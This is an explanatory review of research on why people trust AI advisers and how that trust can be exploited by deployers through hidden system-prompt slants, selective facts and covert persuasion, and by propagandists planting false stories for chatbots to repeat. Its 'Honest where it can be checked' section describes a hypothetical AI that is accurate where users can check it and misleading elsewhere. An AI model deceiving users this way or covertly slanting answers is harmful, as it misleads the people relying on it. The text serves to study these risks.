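Much of the AI's early success at persuasion also came from what it said, not from trust alone. In the third experiment, among participants who received feedback, the AI won 61% to 74% of first disagreements in conversation but only about 30% when it gave a bare hint. The success rate of hints still followed the same pattern as that of conversations. Over the first four questions, it stayed at around 30% for the AI that was always right and fell to 4% for the one that was always wrong.

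### Why did human advisers gain so little?

Over all five conversations in the fourth experiment, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In the final conversation, people ended up with the AI's answer 35 percentage points more often if its record was perfect than if it was mixed. For the human adviser, the difference was only 6 points, which could be due to chance.

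This doesn't necessarily show a special readiness to trust machines, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an answer the researchers had assigned, and many of them didn't understand why it was right. One correctly argued that a helium balloon moves forwards in an accelerating car, but explained that the helium made it "defy gravity". When arguing for a true answer, humans made a false statement in 35% of conversations and the AI in about 5%. The AI's messages were also four times as long. Still, people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its past answers seem a better guide to its next one.

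Participants who had an always-right adviser estimated that it made few mistakes, whether it was a human or an AI, but they rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the human). This may be because a correct answer with a bad explanation can look like luck. An expert human adviser who could explain the answers might gain as much from a good record as the AI did, but the experiment didn't include any experts.

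Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% guessed that it was an AI, so that belief could have helped persuade them. But about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest of that group.

### After a mistake

An AI that loses people's trust through an error can regain some of it. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people through three rounds of simulated financial advice. A single inaccurate recommendation substantially reduced their trust, and the error accounted for about 14% of the variation in their trust ratings. An explanation afterwards restored their trust, and there was some evidence that it ended up higher than before the error. Trust fell and recovered more sharply among people who knew more about finance.

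If that last result holds up, an adviser that explains its errors well could keep more trust than its accuracy warrants. An explanation can justify renewed trust when it shows that the cause was unusual or has been fixed. But the failure gives the user one more reason to doubt the adviser, and a fluent explanation doesn't remove that reason unless later answers improve.

Other work gives less reason for optimism about recovery. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* draws on earlier research in which people start a relationship with fairly high trust, and rebuilding trust after a violation is harder than establishing it. Over 21 cases, the trust of clinicians in the pilot study declined in one series and held fairly steady in another, perhaps because the errors fell in different places or were harder to spot.

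A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found little research on how the timing of errors affects trust, and the results conflict. It also raises the possibility that people who see many errors get used to them and stop noticing them. Most of this research measures trust with ratings, which may not match what people do.

### From one subject to another

An AI's record on one subject affects how much people trust it on others. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a simulated assistant was right on 30% of grammar problems, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures, and participants did the three tasks in random order. When one person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Higher estimates also made people more likely to let the AI answer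 for them.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That standard seems too strict for real chatbots, since a model that writes good code is often good at mathematics too, but it is hard to know how far to generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether it will get another right.

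The paper shows that a model can be more accurate on every question and still cause more errors in use. Suppose one chatbot answers 50% of simple tax questions and 30% of difficult ones correctly, while a better one answers 95% and 40%. People who try both on simple questions will give up on the first and take their difficult questions to an accountant. They will ask the second their difficult questions too, and it will get 60% of them wrong. This can happen even if nobody deceives them and every answer they checked was correct.

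### Honest where it can be checked

An adviser who wants to deceive can create the same situation on purpose, by telling the truth until a lie would be more useful. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. In its models, the adviser benefits from building a reputation by supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

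During the Second World War, the Germans gained control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate and important information over its radios. They presumably meant to preserve Moscow's trust until a false report could do the most damage. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) recounts this case and describes a waiter who would steer the first customer at a large table towards a cheaper starter. The party then tended to follow his advice to order the most expensive wine.

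Their experiment modelled this tactic as a 20-round game. In each round, a sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and told a receiver, truthfully or not, which it was. The receiver decided how far to believe the sender and then learned the truth. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One in five senders was a computer program that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the truth.

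About 28% of these hostile senders were truthful for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the share that standard game theory predicted. Receivers trusted these senders too much, and the senders earned more than those who used other tactics. Telling receivers what the human senders wanted made little difference at first, though people learned from playing the game repeatedly.

The receivers' mistake is easy to make. They knew that human senders lied about half the time. If human senders lied at random, only one in 16 would tell the truth four times in a row. A receiver who had heard four truths could then be 80% sure of facing an honest program, and would put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10%. But if a quarter of the human senders were saving their lie for the fifth round, the chance of a lie after the same four truths would be 50%.

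In the game, the receiver discovered the lie immediately and lost trust. An AI adviser could avoid even that loss of trust by misleading people only on subjects where they are unlikely to notice. It might be consistently accurate about programming, where bad code fails, but mislead people about a company's past conduct or the likely effects of a law, where most users will never find out. Its success with code is real evidence that it is capable, but almost no evidence about whether it is honest on the other subjects, because an honest adviser and a selectively honest one would produce the same code.

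In the model, the checked record raises *c* to 0.93 but should not change *h*, the probability that the adviser is reporting honestly on the subject. If *h* is 1, the listener's belief in the false claim rises from 5% to 37%. It rises to 22% if the listener allows a 10% chance that the adviser has an agenda on that subject, and to only 9% if the chance is 50%. A listener who treats good code as evidence of honesty on all other subjects will therefore believe the claim far more strongly than the record supports.

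Discovering a false answer might not stop people from following an AI into error. After four falsehoods in a row, participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues thought it about equally likely that the AI had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The difference matters because an honest error in a tax answer is a reason to check the adviser's other tax answers, while a deliberate falsehood is a reason to doubt everything it has said on subjects where it had something to gain, including answers nobody can check.

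## How could the company running an AI exploit users' trust?

An adviser can be accurate about code and misleading about politics only if somebody controls what it says on each subject. For a chatbot, that is the deployer, the company, government or person that offers it to users and sets its instructions. The deployer also benefits from the trust users develop over months of good answers, although users can learn little from those answers about what the deployer wants.

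In experiments, slanted AI assistants have shifted people's opinions, often without their noticing. But the researchers made sure every participant encountered the disputed subject. A company can't be sure its users will, because they choose what to discuss. When researchers hid persuasion in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, it changed hardly anyone's mind.

### What a deployer controls

The company running a chatbot controls its answers, whereas an advertiser can buy space next to them. The company writes the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. It can also train the model to favour certain kinds of answer, and it decides which websites and databases the model can search.

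A company could change its chatbot's political advice just by changing which sources the chatbot uses. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment from the last week of Japan's general election in February 2026. Researchers gave five models from three companies the profiles of various voters and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning policy positions, and the researchers traced this to the sources the models could access. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) tracked what five models searched for and cited on that year's US Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Nobody has shown that a company arranged either result to help a party. Outsiders can also try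 to change a chatbot's advice by planting material for it to find.

A chatbot can mislead people using only true statements by selecting which facts to present. Suppose there are three facts for a claim and three against it, and each favourable fact doubles the odds that the claim is true while each unfavourable one halves them. A reader who starts out 30% confident and sees all six should stay at 30%. A reader who sees only the three favourable facts, and assumes they are a fair sample, will end up 77% confident. Checking the facts won't correct this, because they are all true, and confirming them may even increase the reader's trust in the chatbot. The reader would need to consider whether the chatbot would have found three favourable facts even if the claim were false, in which case those facts are no evidence for it.

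A company can influence people who have no preference yet by choosing how its AI ranks options and which one it selects by default. Someone who asks the AI to suggest savings accounts may consider only the first one on the list, and an AI agent that books travel may choose the airline itself. The user has raised the subject and is about to act on the answer, so the company has a much better chance to influence them than an advertiser usually does.

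The company running an AI can also learn from a long relationship with its users. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store information about people's backgrounds and use it to tailor answers. A company with millions of conversations can compare wordings to see which ones people accept. It can also see which objections someone raised before buying a product, while an outside advertiser may know only what they bought.

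All of this works better if users think the chatbot has no agenda, so a company with an agenda has good reason to hide it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive, and found that disclosing an AI's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on every one, by an estimated two points or more. Costello and colleagues had found no clear loss of persuasiveness from a milder disclosure that also described the AI as neutral.

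### Suggestions that finish the sentence

A biased assistant can influence people even when it isn't giving advice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. It affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

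Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without AI help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could press the tab key to accept them. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

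People who got the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so something about writing with the AI added to the influence of its arguments. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who saw suggestions but accepted none of them.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Suggestions from GPT-4 again moved people's opinions towards the AI's side, while the control group's opinions did not change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most denied that it had influenced them. Telling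 people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

This is strong evidence that a deployer can shift opinions through a tool that people barely think of as a source, but much weaker evidence about perceived competence. People may have inferred their beliefs from what they had just written, as self-perception theory proposes, or the suggestions may have brought one side's arguments to mind. Neither explanation requires people to think autocomplete is an expert, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't design the experiments to tell the two apart. They also measured attitudes only over the short term.

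### Accurate summaries with a slant

A chatbot's reputation for knowing facts matters more when people use it to look something up. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote separate versions with its default framing, a liberal framing and a conservative framing. All of GPT-4o's summaries were factually accurate.

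Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate.

| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default framing | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Each version of the AI summary differed significantly from Wikipedia. The liberal framing affected liberals, moderates and conservatives about equally, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's leanings and produced less effective text.

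The gap between the default summaries and Wikipedia has been interpreted as a sign of GPT-4o's latent bias, meaning a slant that comes from training rather than from anyone's request. But it could equally reflect a slant in Wikipedia, since no summary can be perfectly neutral. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids this problem because the same model wrote both. The gap between those versions was 0.31 points, and a company running the AI could produce it with an instruction that readers never see.

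Karell acknowledged in an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects were modest. Karell thought they might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, which the experiment couldn't test, and expected no effect for better-known events such as the September 11 attacks. This expectation matches what Kumkale and colleagues found for human sources.

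### Slant and flattery together

Many people also have no firm view on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which an AI search tool gave people information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

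People who believed in the machine heuristic were more susceptible to the slant, but people who already trusted AI were less susceptible, which is odd if deployers exploit trust. Perhaps people who trust AI in general tend to be experienced users who have learned to question particular answers. The machine heuristic is closer to an assumption of honesty. A person who applies it in effect sets *h*, the chance that the source is honest, close to 1 without considering who set the chatbot's instructions. Both results are only correlations, because the researchers could not assign either belief at random.

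Flattery may also make a chatbot look neutral. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People tended to see these chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. A company could therefore have its chatbot agree with users on most subjects to seem fair, and slant its answers on the few subjects the company cared about.

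Other research is more reassuring about flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that sycophantic AI advice made people's choices less polarised on average, and that people did not prefer more sycophantic advice.

### A neutral tone against the experts

Flattery and tailoring aren't always an advantage. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an assistant argued against a panel of experts on a subject that participants knew nothing about. The researchers tested four versions of the assistant, each with about 100 people. One was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Another explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The third did both, and the fourth did neither. All four used the same arguments.

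Of the participants who had first approved the experts' recommended budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget later approved it. The assistant never told anyone to reject the budget or openly disagreed with the experts.

The neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the loss about seven points smaller on a scale of 0 to 100. With both, the loss was almost as large as with the neutral assistant, and the 3.6-point difference could be due to chance. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed whether people approved the budget.

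One explanation is that emojis and praise made the assistant seem less competent, or made its purpose more obvious. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about flood barriers. Participants who rated the assistant as more competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less. The researchers measured trust afterwards, so people may have rated the assistant as competent because it had convinced them.

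People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly thought the assistant was less competent, yet they were more likely to follow it. Familiarity with AI may therefore offer little protection. The scenario was fictional and a bad decision had no consequences for participants, so the share who deferred would probably be lower with a real budget. But the finding on style matters for the debate about personal data, because a chatbot that seems competent and impartial may persuade users even if the company knows little about them.

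### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people would read or write about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use a chatbot for eight weeks without assigning topics. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

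| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The estimated covert effect is so small that there might be no real effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero, or two or three times the estimate.

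Part of the reason is probably that people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Most persuasion experiments guarantee that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. If an open conversation persuades 21 people in 100, but only one user in ten raises the subject, equally persuasive covert conversations would persuade about two users in 100.

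Covert arguments are probably weaker too. An AI that has to stay inconspicuous can't put 30 claims about tariffs into an answer about a household budget, so it loses much of what seemed to make AI more persuasive than human experts. The user is also focused on another task. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

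A company could make the subject come up more often, for example by suggesting questions or adding political asides, but users would then be more likely to notice the persuasion. This trade-off protects people quite well on subjects they rarely discuss with a chatbot and already have opinions about, but less well when they ask directly which product to buy or what a ballot measure would do. The autocomplete and ranked-choice experiments are closer to the latter situation, and the eight-week experiment doesn't contradict them.

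Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their conclusion is convincing for the kind of influence they tested, but their experiment covered one policy at a time and people who already had a view. A company could still influence many opinions at once, or focus on people who don't have an opinion.

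### What would one point mean?

If a company's chatbot had 300 million users and half of them already agreed with the company on a question, covertly persuading 1% of the rest could change about 1.5 million minds, spread across many countries. Taking 1% of all users would give three million, which is too high. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each participant already believed, but a company with an agenda would push everyone in one direction, so it could win over only the users who disagreed with it.

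An effect of one percentage point is not trivial in politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than that, and campaigns still spend heavily on advertising. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to flip an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Donald Trump won that state by about 44,000 votes in 2016, so about 22,000 of his voters switching sides would have reversed the result there. But Naaman was talking about votes, and changing someone's opinion on one policy seldom changes how they vote.

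The number of people who ask chatbots about politics also limits the effect. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 13% of eligible British voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. Even if the same slanted chatbot had moved all of them by the full 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, opinion across the electorate would have moved by 1.7 points. With the 1.9 points that remained months later, the shift would have been about 0.2 points. The share of voters who use chatbots this way has probably grown since then. By the US midterms in November 2026, millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and chatbots were recommending candidates, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can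 mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such calculations have little to do with reality so far. If AI is more persuasive than the best humans, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be using it with visible results, and Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are. This is a good argument against the more alarming predictions, but it is less convincing about companies running AI, because outsiders would struggle to detect a one-point shift. They would need to know which users got slanted answers, which normally only the company knows, and what those users would otherwise have thought.

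### When the owner changes the instructions

The clearest documented cases of a chatbot's political answers changing after somebody altered its instructions involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

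Two months later, Grok posted racist and antisemitic material on X. Shu and colleagues report that this followed a change to its instructions that permitted "politically incorrect" claims. This time the company made the change itself, though nothing suggests that it wanted those particular posts.

Both cases show how quickly a few lines of text can change what a chatbot tells a very large audience, though neither is evidence that Grok persuaded anyone. In the May case, the change apparently didn't need the company's approval. Outsiders were bound to notice these changes because Grok's replies were irrelevant or offensive. If somebody had instructed it to leave out one good argument whenever a user asked about immigration, each answer would have looked normal.

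### Is a neutral reputation worth protecting?

A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has a strong commercial reason not to be caught slanting its answers. Its customers include people of every political persuasion, and businesses that don't want an assistant with somebody else's agenda. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also describes penalties in the US and UK for campaigns that use AI to persuade. Suspicion would make the slant less effective, just as warnings about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

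But the company loses its reputation only if people find out. Slanting answers is profitable when the gain is greater than the cost of exposure multiplied by the chance of it. For example, a slant might earn a company $10 million, while exposure would cost it $1 billion. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $50 million and the slant isn't worth it. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 million and the slant is profitable. Commercial incentives therefore discourage crude, widespread manipulation much more than rare, subtle omissions, which are harder to detect. Employees who might talk to journalists raise the chance of exposure, as do researchers who regularly test chatbots' answers.

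A company's owner may value political influence enough to accept losing some customers, and a government may pressure a company that would rather stay neutral. A company could even advertise its chatbot's politics, as partisan newspapers do. It would then attract users who mostly agreed with it already, and would have more trouble persuading anyone else.

Users can't reliably reward neutrality if they can't recognise it. Most people in the autocomplete experiments thought a deliberately biased assistant was balanced, and people in the flattery experiments mistook agreement for fairness. A company that judges its chatbot's neutrality by user ratings could therefore make it more agreeable without making it fairer. Outside tests are a better check, at least when everyone gets the same answers. If a chatbot tailors its answers to what it remembers about each user, a researcher with a new account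 may miss bias in the answers other users get.

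## How do outside propagandists exploit trust in AI?

Outsiders can take advantage of a chatbot's reputation even though they can't rewrite its instructions. A propagandist can publish false stories where a chatbot will find and repeat them. Someone arguing on social media can quote a chatbot's answer as if it came from a neutral judge. People running an influence operation (an organised attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it) can use AI to promote human experts and research institutes that don't exist. Investigators have documented examples of all three tactics, but have much less evidence that any of them changed many people's minds.

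### Stories planted for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, separate from the newspaper in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. According to Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, it only republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and argue that the network is trying to influence chatbots more than human readers.

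This tactic, known as LLM grooming, could work in two ways. Developers may collect the articles as training data, so that a model learns the false claims. Or a chatbot may find an article when it searches the web to answer a question. Changing a model through its training data probably takes many copies, but one page that ranks well in a web search may be enough to influence a chatbot's answer.

A propagandist who gets a chatbot to repeat a claim gains the chatbot's credibility. The reader from the first section is 30% sure of a claim. If they see it on a website they consider competent (*c* = 0.9) but 90% likely to have an agenda, their belief should rise only to 32%. If they get it from a chatbot they consider equally competent and entirely honest, their belief should rise to 80%, although the evidence for the claim is no better.

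Some propagandists clearly like the idea of influencing AI. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a network of fake local news sites, not for Pravda, so his remark is weak evidence of what Pravda's operators intended. Propagandists also have reason to boast because they need to justify their budgets.

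Chatbots sometimes repeat planted stories to users as fact. Euronews (2025) describes a fabricated news report, with AI-generated audio, in which the leader of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, supposedly compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". When researchers asked chatbots about it, six, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the claim as fact. Several linked to Pravda sites.

### Why do the audits disagree?

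Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots and reported that the chatbots repeated Pravda's false claims 33% of the time. The following month, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each question eight times per chatbot. Their paper in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

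The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its loaded questions by saying that some real users want their assumptions confirmed and some want help producing propaganda. Loaded questions are a sensible way to test how easily people can misuse a chatbot, but the resulting average doesn't measure how often ordinary users get false answers.

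The 5% figure isn't a reliable estimate of that either. Three of the 13 questions concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The chatbots also gave mostly consistent answers to repeated questions, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions would.

Other audits have counted citations, which is different from counting repeated claims, because a chatbot can cite a Russian website to debunk it or repeat a Russian claim without citing anything. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, analysed 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine and found that 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Only two links in the test went to the Pravda network.

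The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, reported a far higher figure in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), where 57% of chatbot answers about three international conflicts cited "state-aligned propaganda." But FDD's definition includes Al Jazeera, which chatbots cited 52% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies that outlet. Every question also ended with an instruction to cite sources. FDD acknowledges that the answers were often more balanced than the articles they cited.

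A chatbot can do harm by citing a propaganda outlet. ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani website, alongside verified sources. Maristany de las Casas points out that this made the article look authoritative. Readers who never open the links may think the answer is well supported.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, tested in January on ten false claims in the news, repeated them more than 28% of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, journalists worked with NewsGuard to ask the six most popular chatbots in the US 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

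NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it started correctly, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published one, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

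| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Repeated a false claim from Pravda | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Supported a false claim linked to the Kremlin | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Repeated a false claim in the news | Over 28% |
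| FDD, March 2026 | Cited "state-aligned" media of any country | 57% |
| NPR, August 2026 | Failed to debunk a false state-backed story | About 25% |

The wording of a question also affects which sources an AI cites. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones, and 24% of answers to users who demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. People who already lean towards a propagandist's position may therefore get more of the propagandist's material.

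The chatbots had also changed. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had given them access to the web and made them decline fewer questions over the previous year. Both changes made chatbots more useful but gave them more opportunities to repeat a planted story.

A chatbot that fails a quarter of the time may still be better than a search engine. NPR found that search engines failed to challenge false stories more often than chatbots did, counting a search as a failure when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results, which is more worrying because users see the summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

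### Grooming or data voids?

The Harvard paper also disputes that grooming explains why chatbots cite Pravda. It attributes the citations to data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online, so poor sources dominate search results and chatbot answers. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The paper argues that successful grooming would have produced such links in answers to broader questions too.

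But the grooming and data-void explanations are compatible. An invented story starts out in a data void, because no honest outlet has covered an event that never happened. A propagandist who wanted chatbots to repeat a falsehood would choose this kind of topic, and the results would look like those in the paper. The paper's findings are better evidence against the more alarming idea that Pravda's millions of articles have changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects.

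Reputable publishers may unintentionally help create data voids. FDD cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles, while state media usually allow it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

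Governments that control most of what people publish in a language can influence models on a larger scale than the Pravda network, which has no comparable control over what people write in English. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

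Researchers don't know whether anyone is grooming LLMs on a large scale. Maristany de las Casas says they don't have enough access to data to find out. Researchers wrote the questions used in the audits, so the results don't show how many real users received a planted claim or how many believed it.

### Quoting a chatbot as a neutral judge

Anyone on X can tag Grok in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in public, usually within minutes. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Many people who ask want to know the answer, but some tag Grok to mock the post's author.

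Grok can misjudge posts, but human fact-checkers also disagree about them. Across 100 posts, its ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the research, covering 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. The posts were evidently hard to judge, so the low agreement doesn't mean Grok was wrong about nearly half of them.

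Readers usually have to trust Grok's verdict without a specific source to check. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or linked to one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, so it wasn't simply dismissing everything.

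Verdicts like these can change people's beliefs even when the verdicts are wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 Americans to rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discuss each headline with a fact-checking chatbot, and rate it again. One chatbot used left-leaning news sources and the other used right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect the politics of its sources. Participants used both chatbots in turn in the first study and chose one in the second.

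| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A chatbot's wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. Wrong verdicts had less effect on trust in false headlines. A propagandist might therefore find it easier to use a chatbot to discredit a real story than to convince people of an invented one. This comparison is tentative, because the researchers didn't choose at random which headlines the chatbots got wrong. The evidence on those headlines may have been unusually confusing, which could have affected participants too.

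People's trust shifted even when they thought the chatbot's politics were far from their own. By contrast, *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which people split along party lines in their responses to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Nobody had heard of the chatbots that He and colleagues used, whereas many Americans already associate Grok with Elon Musk. As in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a reputation for bias seems to make a chatbot less persuasive, so a propagandist would do best to quote one that the audience considers neutral.

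People already cite chatbots' wrong verdicts to discredit true information. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes users citing Grok and ChatGPT to accuse California's governor, Gavin Newsom, of sharing fake photos. The photos were real, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published them.

In another case, Grok misdated genuine footage from October 2025 to 2017 and cited "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* traces part of the error to a Community Note (a correction written by an X user) that other users had not yet approved. Grok gave the right date two days later. A propagandist could try to cause such an error by submitting a false note.

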